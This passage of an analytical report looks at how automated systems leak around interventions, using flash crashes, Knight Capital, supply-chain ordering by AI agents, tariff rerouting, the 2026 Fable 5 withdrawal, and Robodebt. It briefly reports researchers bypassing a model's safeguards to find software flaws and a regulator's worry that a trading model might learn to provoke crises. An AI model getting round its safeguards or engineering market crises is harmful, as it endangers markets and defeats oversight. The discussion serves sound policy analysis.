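which gives *S* = 1,800 ÷ (1 − 0.09*k*). If the first buyer keeps every contract, *k* is 1 and the program sells about 1,980 a minute. If *k* is 5, it sells about 3,270, and if *k* is 10, it sells 18,000. Once *k* passes 11, sales never settle and simply keep growing. The resold contracts look like fresh demand to the program, although nobody new has arrived to buy.

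Many of the first buyers on 6 May were *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs trade constantly but hold very little at any moment. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The E-mini fell 3 percent in those four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price dropped another 1.7 percent. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

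At that moment a *circuit breaker*, a rule that automatically halts trading when prices move too far too fast, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, so one sale can trigger the next. According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), the exchange suspended trades if a chain of these orders would have moved the E-mini more than 6 index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price.

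Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and prices steadied and then climbed. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts while prices were falling, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes while prices were mostly rising. Heavy selling alone therefore doesn't explain the crash. Prices had also fallen because buyers had left, and buyers were now coming back.

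A second crisis hit individual shares just as the E-mini began to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move, so that staff could check for bad data or mounting losses. The pause was a sensible precaution for each firm, but many firms paused at once. Some orders to sell at any price could then be matched only with *stub quotes*, placeholder offers as low as a penny that firms post because they must keep quoting. Another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40.

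This second crisis suggests that giving every program in a market an off switch is not enough to make the market safe. These systems had off switches that worked as designed, and using them made the market worse.

### Arguments about the cause

Researchers still disagree about why prices fell and recovered. Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records that identified the account behind each trade. They selected 16 high-frequency accounts based on their trading over the three days before the crash, and measured how the accounts' holdings moved with prices from second to second. This relationship did not change when prices fell. Together, the high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they would not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. An earlier version of the paper, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), concluded that these traders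 did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Both findings can be true, because trading that is harmless on an ordinary day may do damage when someone is selling a very large amount.

The seller, widely identified as the fund company Waddell & Reed, disputed that it was to blame. Its trades made up about 1 percent of the day's volume, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Some traders quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading* also doubted that its sale caused the crash. But the day's volume is the wrong measure of the sale's effect, because so much of it was the same contracts being traded repeatedly. During the 13 minutes of the fall, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought. The program sold 35,000 contracts in those minutes, more than enough to account for that gap.

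US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) sets out what he admitted. His program placed large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price came close. On the day of the crash, these orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the E-mini. Sarao admitted contributing to the extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, but he cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall.

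Aldrich and colleagues doubt that Sarao caused the crash. They examined order records to the millisecond and found that sell orders far from the market price had little or no relation to later price changes. They think a very large sale in an unsettled market was enough to cause the crash. If Sarao did contribute, the crash is a less clear example of a system failing while all its parts follow the rules, because he was breaking the law.

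A third paper, *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019), stresses the links between markets. Traders who buy wherever a price is low and sell wherever it is high make many separate exchanges work as one. If these traders withdraw, a large seller can reach only the buyers on its own exchange. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, Menkveld and Yueshen report that prices on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were the first to crash. This suggests that the loss of these links may have contributed to the crash, but prices might also drift apart because a crash has already begun.

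### Did the pause work?

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, says the pause gave traders time to enter the orders that led to the recovery. It has an obvious interest in this conclusion, though the regulators' staffs also thought the pause helped.

Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. Published reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, had been falling further behind since the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, late reports were labeled as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterward. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which data to trust. The pause may have been necessary for their return, or it may have been a coincidence. But the regulators' staffs did not think that data delays were the main cause of the crash.

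We can't know what prices would have done without the pause. But if the market had resisted it, prices would probably have kept falling when trading resumed. They didn't, and I know of no account in which the E-mini's decline simply moved to another market.

The pause had two advantages over the orders in the pellet market. First, all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, so the pause reached every trader at once and no rival could take up the business. Second, traders could profit by reversing the crash. A crashed price is a bargain, so buyers push it back up once they have had time to look, whereas sellers in the pellet market profit from a high price, so their pricing programs tend to restore it after a forced cut. The crash is therefore good evidence that compliant programs can make a market unstable, and some evidence that such a market need not resist an intervention that covers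 all of it.

No person ordered the pause. The market was too tightly coupled for that, so the exchange had written the rule in advance.

### A repair that spread the fault

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of faulty trading, and one of its own repairs made the problem worse. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight had been installing new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth server. All the servers still held an old function called Power Peg, and Knight had reused Power Peg's activation signal for the new code. On the eighth server, the signal therefore started Power Peg. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, so the function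 kept sending orders.

When orders with the signal reached the eighth server, it therefore sent out smaller orders without stopping. Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

While the faulty orders were going out, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which was a natural thing to try on the day of an update. But incoming orders still carried the signal, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too. If orders were spread evenly across the eight servers, the attempted repair raised the share of orders that went wrong from one in eight to all of them. Leakage was above one because the system did more harm after the intervention than before.

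Knight's staff could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the servers from the market, but they misunderstood how the system's parts interacted, and the SEC criticised the firm for giving them no clear guidance on when to disconnect. Although each server followed its code exactly, Knight's controls broke SEC rules, so the firm is a poor example of a compliant component.

### Many small halts

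After the 2010 crash, US regulators gave individual shares and funds their own circuit breakers. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes the version in force five years later. Trading in a security stopped for at least five minutes if the best price on offer stayed at the edge of a band around the security's recent average price for more than 15 seconds. For the most heavily traded securities, the band was 10 percent either way when the market opened and 5 percent after 9:45 a.m.

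On 24 August 2015, following turmoil in Asian markets, these breakers halted trading in hundreds of securities. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade like a company's, were hit especially hard, and trading paused at least once in 302 of the 1,569 listed in the US. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products (a slightly broader group than ETFs), or about four per product.

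Traders keep an ETF's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Halting securities one at a time, unlike halting all of them, can keep traders from doing this safely, because the fund may be trading while some of its shares are paused, or the other way round. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, argues in *Traders, Start Your Engines* that the exchanges' failure to coordinate how they reopened trading may have contributed to the day's trouble. According to Markets Media, halts can also prevent a security from recovering after a sharp drop, and the SEC later approved common rules for reopening.

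The evidence that the halts made things worse is weaker than the evidence about Knight. Gerig and Murphy, who worked at the SEC, found that ETFs with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. ETFs that lost the most standing orders were five times as likely to pause as those that lost the fewest. These results help explain why ETFs paused, but they don't show what effect the pauses had. A fund that paused four times may already have been in more trouble.

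A halt of the whole stock market was also available that morning, but it required a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility* reports that SPY fell 7.8 percent but the official index fell only 5.2 percent, so the halt was never triggered. The index used prices from each share's home exchange, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 percent of its companies in the index. For the others, the index still used Friday's closing prices, so the halt depended on a figure that was partly out of date.

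### China's circuit breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016 and withdrew it after four trading days. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed after about 14 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

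Many people blamed the *magnet effect*, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so bring about the halt that was meant to calm them. Suppose a fund needs to sell shares today. Selling at once means accepting a price 1 percent lower than it would get by waiting for a good moment. If the market closes before it sells, it expects to lose 4 percent. The fund should sell at once if it thinks the chance of a closure is above 25 percent. Each fund's sale is prudent, but it pushes the price closer to the limit, which raises the chance of a closure and gives the next fund more reason to sell.

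The timing fits this account, since prices on 7 January fell from the first limit to the second within about two minutes of trading resuming. But the same thing could have happened if sellers had built up during the halt in response to bad news. China's central bank had set a weaker exchange rate that morning, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. Big falls also continued without the breaker, with Shanghai's main index losing more than 5 percent on 11 January and more than 6 percent on 26 January.

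In the United States, by comparison, the market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021). Each halt came after a 7 percent fall. Prices never reached the next limit, at 13 percent, although the S&P 500 ended one of the four days down 12 percent. If limits always attracted prices strongly, trading would probably have halted again that day.

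The US limits, however, were six percentage points apart, while China's were only two. The second US limit would also have brought just another 15-minute pause, so traders had less reason to fear being locked in. A magnet effect probably added to the selling in China, but four days of trading is too little data to tell how much. A proper test would compare how fast prices fall as they approach a limit with how fast they fall after equally bad news when there is no limit.

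China's circuit breaker stopped trading, so leakage was zero if we measure it by trading. But it didn't calm the market, which was what the regulator wanted.

### A crash without a common halt

Cryptocurrency markets had no shared mechanism for halting trading when prices collapsed on 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened a new 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many exchanges in different countries, each with its own rules. Within a day, exchanges had forcibly closed about $19 billion of positions that traders had opened with borrowed money, according to the data company CoinGlass.

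These closures, called *liquidations*, are automatic. A trader who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price falls 10 percent, so the exchange sells the position shortly before that point. The sale pushes the price down and can trigger more liquidations. If each dollar of forced selling leads to another 50 cents of forced selling, an initial $1 billion grows to a total of $2 billion. At 90 cents, it grows to $10 billion.

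Some exchanges also used *auto-deleveraging*, which closes profitable positions when the losing traders' stakes and the exchange's reserves can't cover the losses. This protects the exchange, but it can close a position that a careful trader held to offset a loss elsewhere. Like the trading firms' pauses in 2010, this safeguard for one part of the market can shift danger to others.

Prices stopped falling and partly recovered within hours, even though nobody had halted the market. That weakens the case that crashes, including the one in 2010, end only when trading is halted. The episode provides little evidence about resistance, because no authority tried to stop the crash. It does show how authority is divided in a fast market, since traders could have kept selling on the other exchanges if one had paused.

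### What financial authorities say about AI

The programs in the 2010 crash followed fairly simple rules. Financial authorities now worry that more capable AI could make firms' decisions more alike. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed correlated markets and reliance on a few suppliers among the main risks of AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and then react in the same way under stress. The Financial Stability Board reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI. In January 2026 a committee of the UK Parliament urged regulators to run stress tests designed around AI.

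Firms that use the same model can be much more likely to stop trading at the same time. Suppose that 20 firms keep a market supplied with offers to buy and sell, and that each pauses in one out of ten shocks. If they decide independently, the chance that more than half pause in the same shock is less than one in a million. If all 20 use the same model and it reacts to the same signal, the chance is one in ten. A regulator who tested any one firm would get the same result in both cases.

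Halting the whole market might also work less well if all the firms used one model. In 2010 the pause gave different people and programs time to reach different conclusions, and some decided to buy. Twenty copies of one model might all reach the same conclusion after the pause as before it. None of the crashes described here tested this conjecture.

The Bank of England committee also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. A person who did this might well be guilty of market manipulation, so the problem is different from that of many models making similar decisions. Warnings about AI in finance often combine the two, but only the second arises when every model complies.

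### Crashes and high prices compared

Flash crashes and algorithmic pricing both involve programs that react to one another. A crash is easy for an overseer to see but hard to stop in time, whereas high prices set by algorithms leave plenty of time to act but are hard to recognise and tend to return.

| | Flash crashes | Algorithmic pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes. The E-mini fell more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. | Slow to develop. In simulations, programs could need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a high price. |
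| Visibility | Obvious at once, though the cause may stay in dispute for years. | Low. Someone has to estimate what the competitive price would have been. |
| Who could stop it | An exchange with a rule written in advance, if all the trading happens there. Otherwise, several exchanges acting together. | An authority that can change the incentives or information of every seller. It may lack the legal power if the sellers made no agreement. |
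| What happened when someone tried | Prices recovered after a five-second pause in 2010. Knight's repair spread the fault, and China withdrew its circuit breaker after four trading days. | After a forced price cut lasting one round, simulated prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. Penalties that applied to every seller worked better. |

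## How could supply chains come to work around an intervention?

The exchange that paused trading in the E-mini in 2010 could stop every E-mini trade at once. A *supply chain*, the series of companies that turn raw materials into a finished product, has no such central point. A manufacturer's direct suppliers are its first tier, their suppliers are its second tier, and so on. Most companies know little about anyone beyond their own suppliers and customers. An order to stop buying a part binds only the companies it names, and the other companies in the chain see only that their sales have changed.

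### How ordering rules amplify a change

Many companies leave routine orders to software. A simple program orders enough each week to replace what a shop sold and bring its stock back to a target. Suppose the shop sells 10 units a week, aims to keep 20 in stock and waits three weeks for each delivery. Sales then rise to 12 a week and stay there. The table compares this program with one that also counts goods on order, and keeps the total at 20 units plus three weeks' sales.

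| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders, ignoring goods on their way | 14 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 18 | 28 | 32 |
| Orders, counting goods on their way | 18 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The first program orders the same missing units again every week until they arrive, then cuts its orders because the shop has too much stock. The shop's supplier sees these orders but not the steady sales behind them. If the supplier uses the same program, its own orders will swing even more. This growth in order swings from the customer back to the factory is called the *bullwhip effect*.

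A ban or a recall also changes sales suddenly, so it can set off the same swings. Even the second program, the better one, can defeat a temporary halt. If a regulator forbids the shop to order for two weeks while sales hold steady at 10 units a week, the program orders 30 units in the third week, the usual 10 plus the 20 it missed. The shop's stock lasts just long enough for that order to arrive. Total purchases are the same as they would have been without the halt, so leakage is one.

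### The beer game, with people and with AI agents

People tend to order like the first program. The standard demonstration is the *beer game*, a classroom exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player decides how much beer to order from the next one up the chain, and the factory decides how much to brew. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed but not delivered costs a dollar.

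*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed 11 games in which 44 players, ranging from undergraduates to senior executives, ran a simulated supply chain. Customers bought 4 cases a week at first and 8 a week from week five onward. The factory's orders climbed to an average peak of 32 cases, so a rise of 4 in customer purchases became a rise of 28 at the factory. The teams' costs were ten times what a well-tuned ordering rule would have achieved with the same information.

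Sterman found that a simple formula explained about 70 percent of the variation in players' orders:

order = expected sales + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order)

Here α is how quickly a player tries to close the gap, and β is the share of the goods on order that the player takes into account. The first program in the table has a β of zero and the second has a β of one, which is the best value in the game. The players' average β was 0.34. Sterman compares them to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives. Most players blamed outside events for the swings, although customer demand had changed only once.

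*Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) found that the effect persisted even when every player knew how customer demand was likely to vary. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), which simulates supply chains with language-model agents, suggests that the effect can arise when players who think ahead about the whole chain interact with players who don't.

Language-model agents can do much better than people on average. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents, with one agent in each of the four roles, to more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Teams running the small model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77 percent lower than the students', and teams running GPT-5 mini had costs 33 percent lower. Teams running older models had costs roughly twice as high as the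 students'.

But the agents behaved erratically when Long and colleagues ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same customer demand in every run. GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst run. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs while the distributor's and factory's orders differed widely, so an inspector who tested only the retailer's agent would have missed the problem.

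Asking the model for each order 100 times and using the most common answer didn't make the chain steadier, which suggests the agents lacked a sound ordering policy and were not just unlucky. Limiting every agent's budget worked better. It cut total costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, because an agent that ran out of stock could no longer respond by placing a huge order.

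### Routing around tariffs

Companies rerouted purchases around government measures long before they had AI agents. In 2018 the United States began imposing extra tariffs on a wide range of Chinese goods. In 2017 China supplied 21.6 percent of the goods the United States imported, but by 2022 it supplied only 16.5 percent, and Vietnam and Mexico had gained ground, according to NBER's *Economics, Politics, and the Evolution of Global Supply Chains*. Tariffs may not explain the whole shift, since the pandemic also gave companies reason to look for new suppliers.

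In *Global Supply Chains*, the economists Alfaro and Chor questioned whether the shift would make the United States less dependent on China. *The Great Reallocation of Global Supply Chains Is Happening*, an article by the industry group Alliance for American Manufacturing, quotes their warning that the United States might still depend on China through Vietnam and Mexico, where Chinese companies were opening factories. Imports from Vietnam and Mexico were also becoming more expensive.

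Suppose an American retailer replaces $100 million of Chinese fans with Vietnamese fans that contain $40 million of Chinese motors and other parts. Leakage is zero if the aim was to cut direct imports from China, but 0.4 if the aim was to rely less on Chinese production. US import records show only the change in direct imports. To study reliance on Chinese production, *Global Supply Chain Rerouting* (Hsu, Peng and Wu, 2024) used customs records of individual shipments to check whether US manufacturers' suppliers in Vietnam and Mexico were buying inputs from China.

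Rerouting took years for some goods. Alfaro and Chor, in *An Anatomy of the Great Reallocation in US Supply Chain Trade*, found that buyers of goods that depend on contracts and long relationships waited at first, and moved away from China mainly between 2021 and 2024. The shift sped up after President Trump announced much broader tariffs in April 2025, and favoured countries with lower tariffs. AI agents might shorten the delay by finding and vetting new suppliers faster, but these trade figures don't show whether they would.

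Much of this rerouting is lawful. Under US customs rules, a product generally comes from the country where it last underwent a "substantial transformation", meaning work that gave it a new name, character or use. A Vietnamese factory that builds fans around Chinese motors may well meet this test, but an exporter that ships finished Chinese fans to Vietnam and relabels them is evading the tariff.

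Some cases fall between these. Even if a company deceives nobody, it can do so little work in the third country that the authorities extend the original duty to its products. The US Commerce Department did this in 2023 to several solar manufacturers in Southeast Asia that used Chinese parts.

Only the lawful rerouting counts as resistance by compliant parts, but a purchasing agent may be unable to tell it from fraud. If its instructions are to buy the cheapest fan from outside China with valid papers, it will act the same way whether the papers are genuine or skilfully forged.

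### What sudden stoppages cost

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined. The computers that crashed made up less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to organisations that other people relied on.

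Amazon's cloud-computing service had a longer failure on 20 October 2025. Two copies of a program were maintaining the internet address of an important database in Virginia. One copy was running late and installed an old set of records just as the other was deleting old sets, so the database ended up with no address. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but by then the system that manages Amazon's servers had such a backlog that they had to limit new work while it recovered. The disruption lasted about 15 hours and affected Snapchat, several British banks and the UK tax authority.

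Both stoppages were accidents, so neither shows a system resisting an order. They do show what a regulator would have to weigh before ordering a similar service to stop. They also show that a stoppage may not end quickly after its cause is removed.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 was a deliberate intervention, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes it as the first to lead to the suspension of general access to an AI model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to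 find software vulnerabilities.

Customers had substitutes besides the DeepSeek model, though no published figures show how much work moved to other models during the withdrawal. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) describes the Chinese company Zhipu filling the gap with its model GLM-5.2. *Fable 5 刚被封杀，OpenRouter 用「多模型协作」搞出了「平替天团」*, from the technology site 雷峰网, presents a combination of models from the service OpenRouter as a replacement.

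Spending data suggest that customers had little work to move when the new models were withdrawn. Tunguz, in *Model Release Exhaustion*, cites figures from the payments company Ramp showing that a month after launch, Fable 5 accounted for 6 percent of the tokens customers bought from Anthropic and 11 percent of their spending. Willison reports that in Ramp's July index, which draws on the bills of 70,000 companies, the older Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 percent of spending on Anthropic's models. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout the withdrawal, so many customers could have continued without leaving Anthropic. Customers also had only three days to build anything around the new models before the withdrawal. Withdrawing a model that companies had relied on for a year could be far more disruptive.

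The order also prompted some customers to protect themselves against the next one. The news service 商傳媒 reports in *美國AI管制催化歐洲企業轉向多角化佈局 防範供應鏈風險* (2026) that Siemens, Renault and the French telecoms company Orange said they were already using American, Chinese and European models. Orange argued that the restrictions showed why Europe needed AI services it could control. The company was comfortable running Chinese models on its own servers because they would send no data abroad. A government can't easily withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded, so if many customers do this, the next such order will have less effect.

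*Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that more than 100 security experts signed a letter calling for the order to be lifted two days after it was issued. They argued that the order deprived defenders of the best tools. They also said that Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, and that many of the signatories regularly used other models. These later claims weaken the first, because defenders lose less if the models are easy to replace.

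Anthropic met Commerce Department officials the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*. That week, G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the models, Clubic reported in *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026).

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. The government therefore got something in return for lifting the controls, and the public record doesn't show how much the outside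 pressure contributed to that decision.

It is also unclear whether the order made anyone safer. Anthropic reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, the order did little to keep that ability from attackers, even if nobody switched models. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, and officials may have worried about abilities that the Amazon report didn't cover. The government also limited one possible source of leakage. ABC News reports that on 26 June OpenAI said it would, at the administration's request, initially offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to approved customers.

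### A scenario: the barred valve

Suppose the hospitals in one country use 100,000 disposable cartridges a month in infusion pumps, the machines that deliver drugs into patients' veins. Half the cartridges contain a valve from one foreign factory. The regulator learns that this valve sometimes sticks and gives patients the wrong dose, and orders the country's cartridge makers to stop buying it.

Every cartridge maker's AI purchasing agent removes the valve from its list within an hour. Makers of safe valves can supply only 15,000 more a month. To fill the gap, the agents order 35,000 valve blocks a month, which are small assemblies of a valve, a filter and some tubing, made abroad.

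The block makers' own agents now need more valves. The block makers' countries allow the barred valve, which has become the cheapest on the market because its main customers have gone, so it ends up in 30,000 of the 35,000 blocks. The sales documents truthfully state that each block meets the required specification, but they don't list its parts. Some cartridge makers' agents also order extra blocks in case of a shortage, so the block makers expand production of a design the regulator would want to stop.

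The regulator's records show that cartridge makers have stopped buying the valve. The regulator expected this to remove 50,000 unsafe cartridges a month, but the real reduction is 20,000, so leakage is 0.6.

Three months later, a hospital engineer opens a faulty cartridge and recognises the valve. By then, manufacturers have used valves and blocks from several suppliers in the same product lines, and hospitals can't tell which cartridges are safe. The regulator could halt all sales until the manufacturers have traced every part, and they would all obey. But tracing would take six weeks, and hospitals have enough cartridges for ten days. After that, they would have to cancel operations and leave some intensive-care patients without their drugs. The regulator issues a warning and lets sales continue.

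Several of these steps have precedents. Anthropic obeyed its order the day it arrived, and American importers turned to other countries when tariffs made Chinese goods more expensive. The indirect dependence that Alfaro and Chor describe is a partial precedent for the valve returning through a lower tier, although tariffs discourage purchases without forbidding them.

Unsafe products have also stayed in use because safe ones were scarce. When car makers recalled Takata airbag inflators that could explode, some temporarily fitted new inflators of the same basic type and had to replace those later. In February 2008, after patients had severe reactions to the blood thinner heparin, Baxter stopped making some vials of the drug. US regulators left the remaining stock on sale for about two weeks because they feared a shortage.

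The rest is conjecture. No one has documented purchasing agents at many companies bringing a barred part back this way unnoticed. The quantities and the fall in price that makes the barred valve attractive to the block makers are invented. Medical-device rules usually require a manufacturer to test and document a change of parts, which would slow the switch and might reveal the valve. A similar substitution would be easier in a less regulated product, though stopping that product might do less harm.

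The regulator could also have written a broader order, barring any cartridge that contained the valve and requiring manufacturers to prove what was inside. Since 2022, the United States has similarly barred goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region unless the importer proves that no forced labour was involved. In the scenario, that broader order would have kept out the unsafe blocks but left hospitals 30,000 cartridges short each month. Existing stock would have covered the gap for about a month, after which hospitals would have needed more safe valves or a rationing plan.

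## How could automated institutions become hard to correct?

The regulator in the valve scenario didn't run the companies it was trying to correct. But even when an institution automates its own decisions, and the people in charge can order a change to the software, correction can take a long time, as two public scandals show. Australia's Robodebt scheme billed hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients for debts it had calculated unlawfully. In the United Kingdom, faults in the Post Office's Horizon accounting system led to the convictions of hundreds of people who ran local branches. Neither system used modern AI. Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, and Horizon was conventional software.

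### Robodebt: from an average to a debt

Australian law bases welfare payments on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported these earnings, and the Department of Human Services compared the reports with annual figures from the tax office. Staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer.

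Robodebt replaced most of this investigation with an averaging calculation, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The software spread a person's earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. If the average for a fortnight was higher than the earnings the person had reported, the software could treat the difference as undeclared income.

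Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. The tax office's figure for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 (a simplified version of the real rules), the apparent debt is 13 × A$425, or A$5,525. A 10 percent penalty brings it to almost A$6,080, though the student owes nothing.

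The department wrote to recipients and told them to go online and explain the difference. If they didn't reply, or confirmed the annual total without knowing how the department would use it, the software raised a debt. The burden of proof had moved from the department to the recipient, who might need payslips from five years earlier, even though the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months.

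In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of recipients didn't respond. The department went ahead anyway and left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people use the website. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

The government had also included Robodebt's savings in its budget before making them. In 2015 it announced a package, consisting mainly of Robodebt, which it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The savings it budgeted from the scheme eventually reached A$4.77 billion, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Anyone who wanted to return to manual checks would have had to find that money elsewhere. The scheme actually saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up.

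### Five years of warnings

The legal magazine LSJ dates the first credible warning to November 2014, before the scheme began. That month, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, received advice that averaging did not comply with the legislation. More warnings followed.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | An internal analysis finds that 95 percent of averaged debts differ from those staff calculated by hand. | Development continues. |
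| November 2014 | Legal advice says that averaging conflicts with the law. | The proposal to Cabinet doesn't mention averaging and says that no new law is necessary. |
| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging is not enough to prove a debt. | The department neither appeals nor changes its practice. |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reports on the scheme. | Officials had misled him about its legal basis. Ministers cite his report as proof that the scheme is lawful. |
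| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice says that averaging is not permissible. | Officials never have the draft finalised and do not act on it. |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advise that averaging cannot support a debt that one recipient is challenging in court. | The department tries to end the case by recalculating her debt as zero. |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, rejects averaging too. | The minister announces an end to debts based solely on averaging eight weeks later. |

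The announcement came on 19 November 2019, five years after the first legal advice and 32 months after the tribunal's ruling. The government then settled a second recipient's court case, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

The tribunal had set aside several debts calculated by averaging income before then. Each time, the department complied in that case but went on averaging other people's income. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so other recipients were unlikely to learn of them. Correcting individual cases also protected the rule, because people who had won their appeals no longer had a reason to challenge it.

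The department responded to public criticism by redesigning the scheme. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department paused the online system in January 2017 and resumed it after the Ombudsman's report. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists four names for the scheme between 2015 and 2019. A later version added a manual step before averaging, but from mid-2017 the department still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 percent of its debt calculations.

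The government refunded A$746 million to 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.75 billion, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia’s Robodebt scheme*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023, long after the court cases had ended the scheme.

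### Horizon: from a shortfall to a conviction

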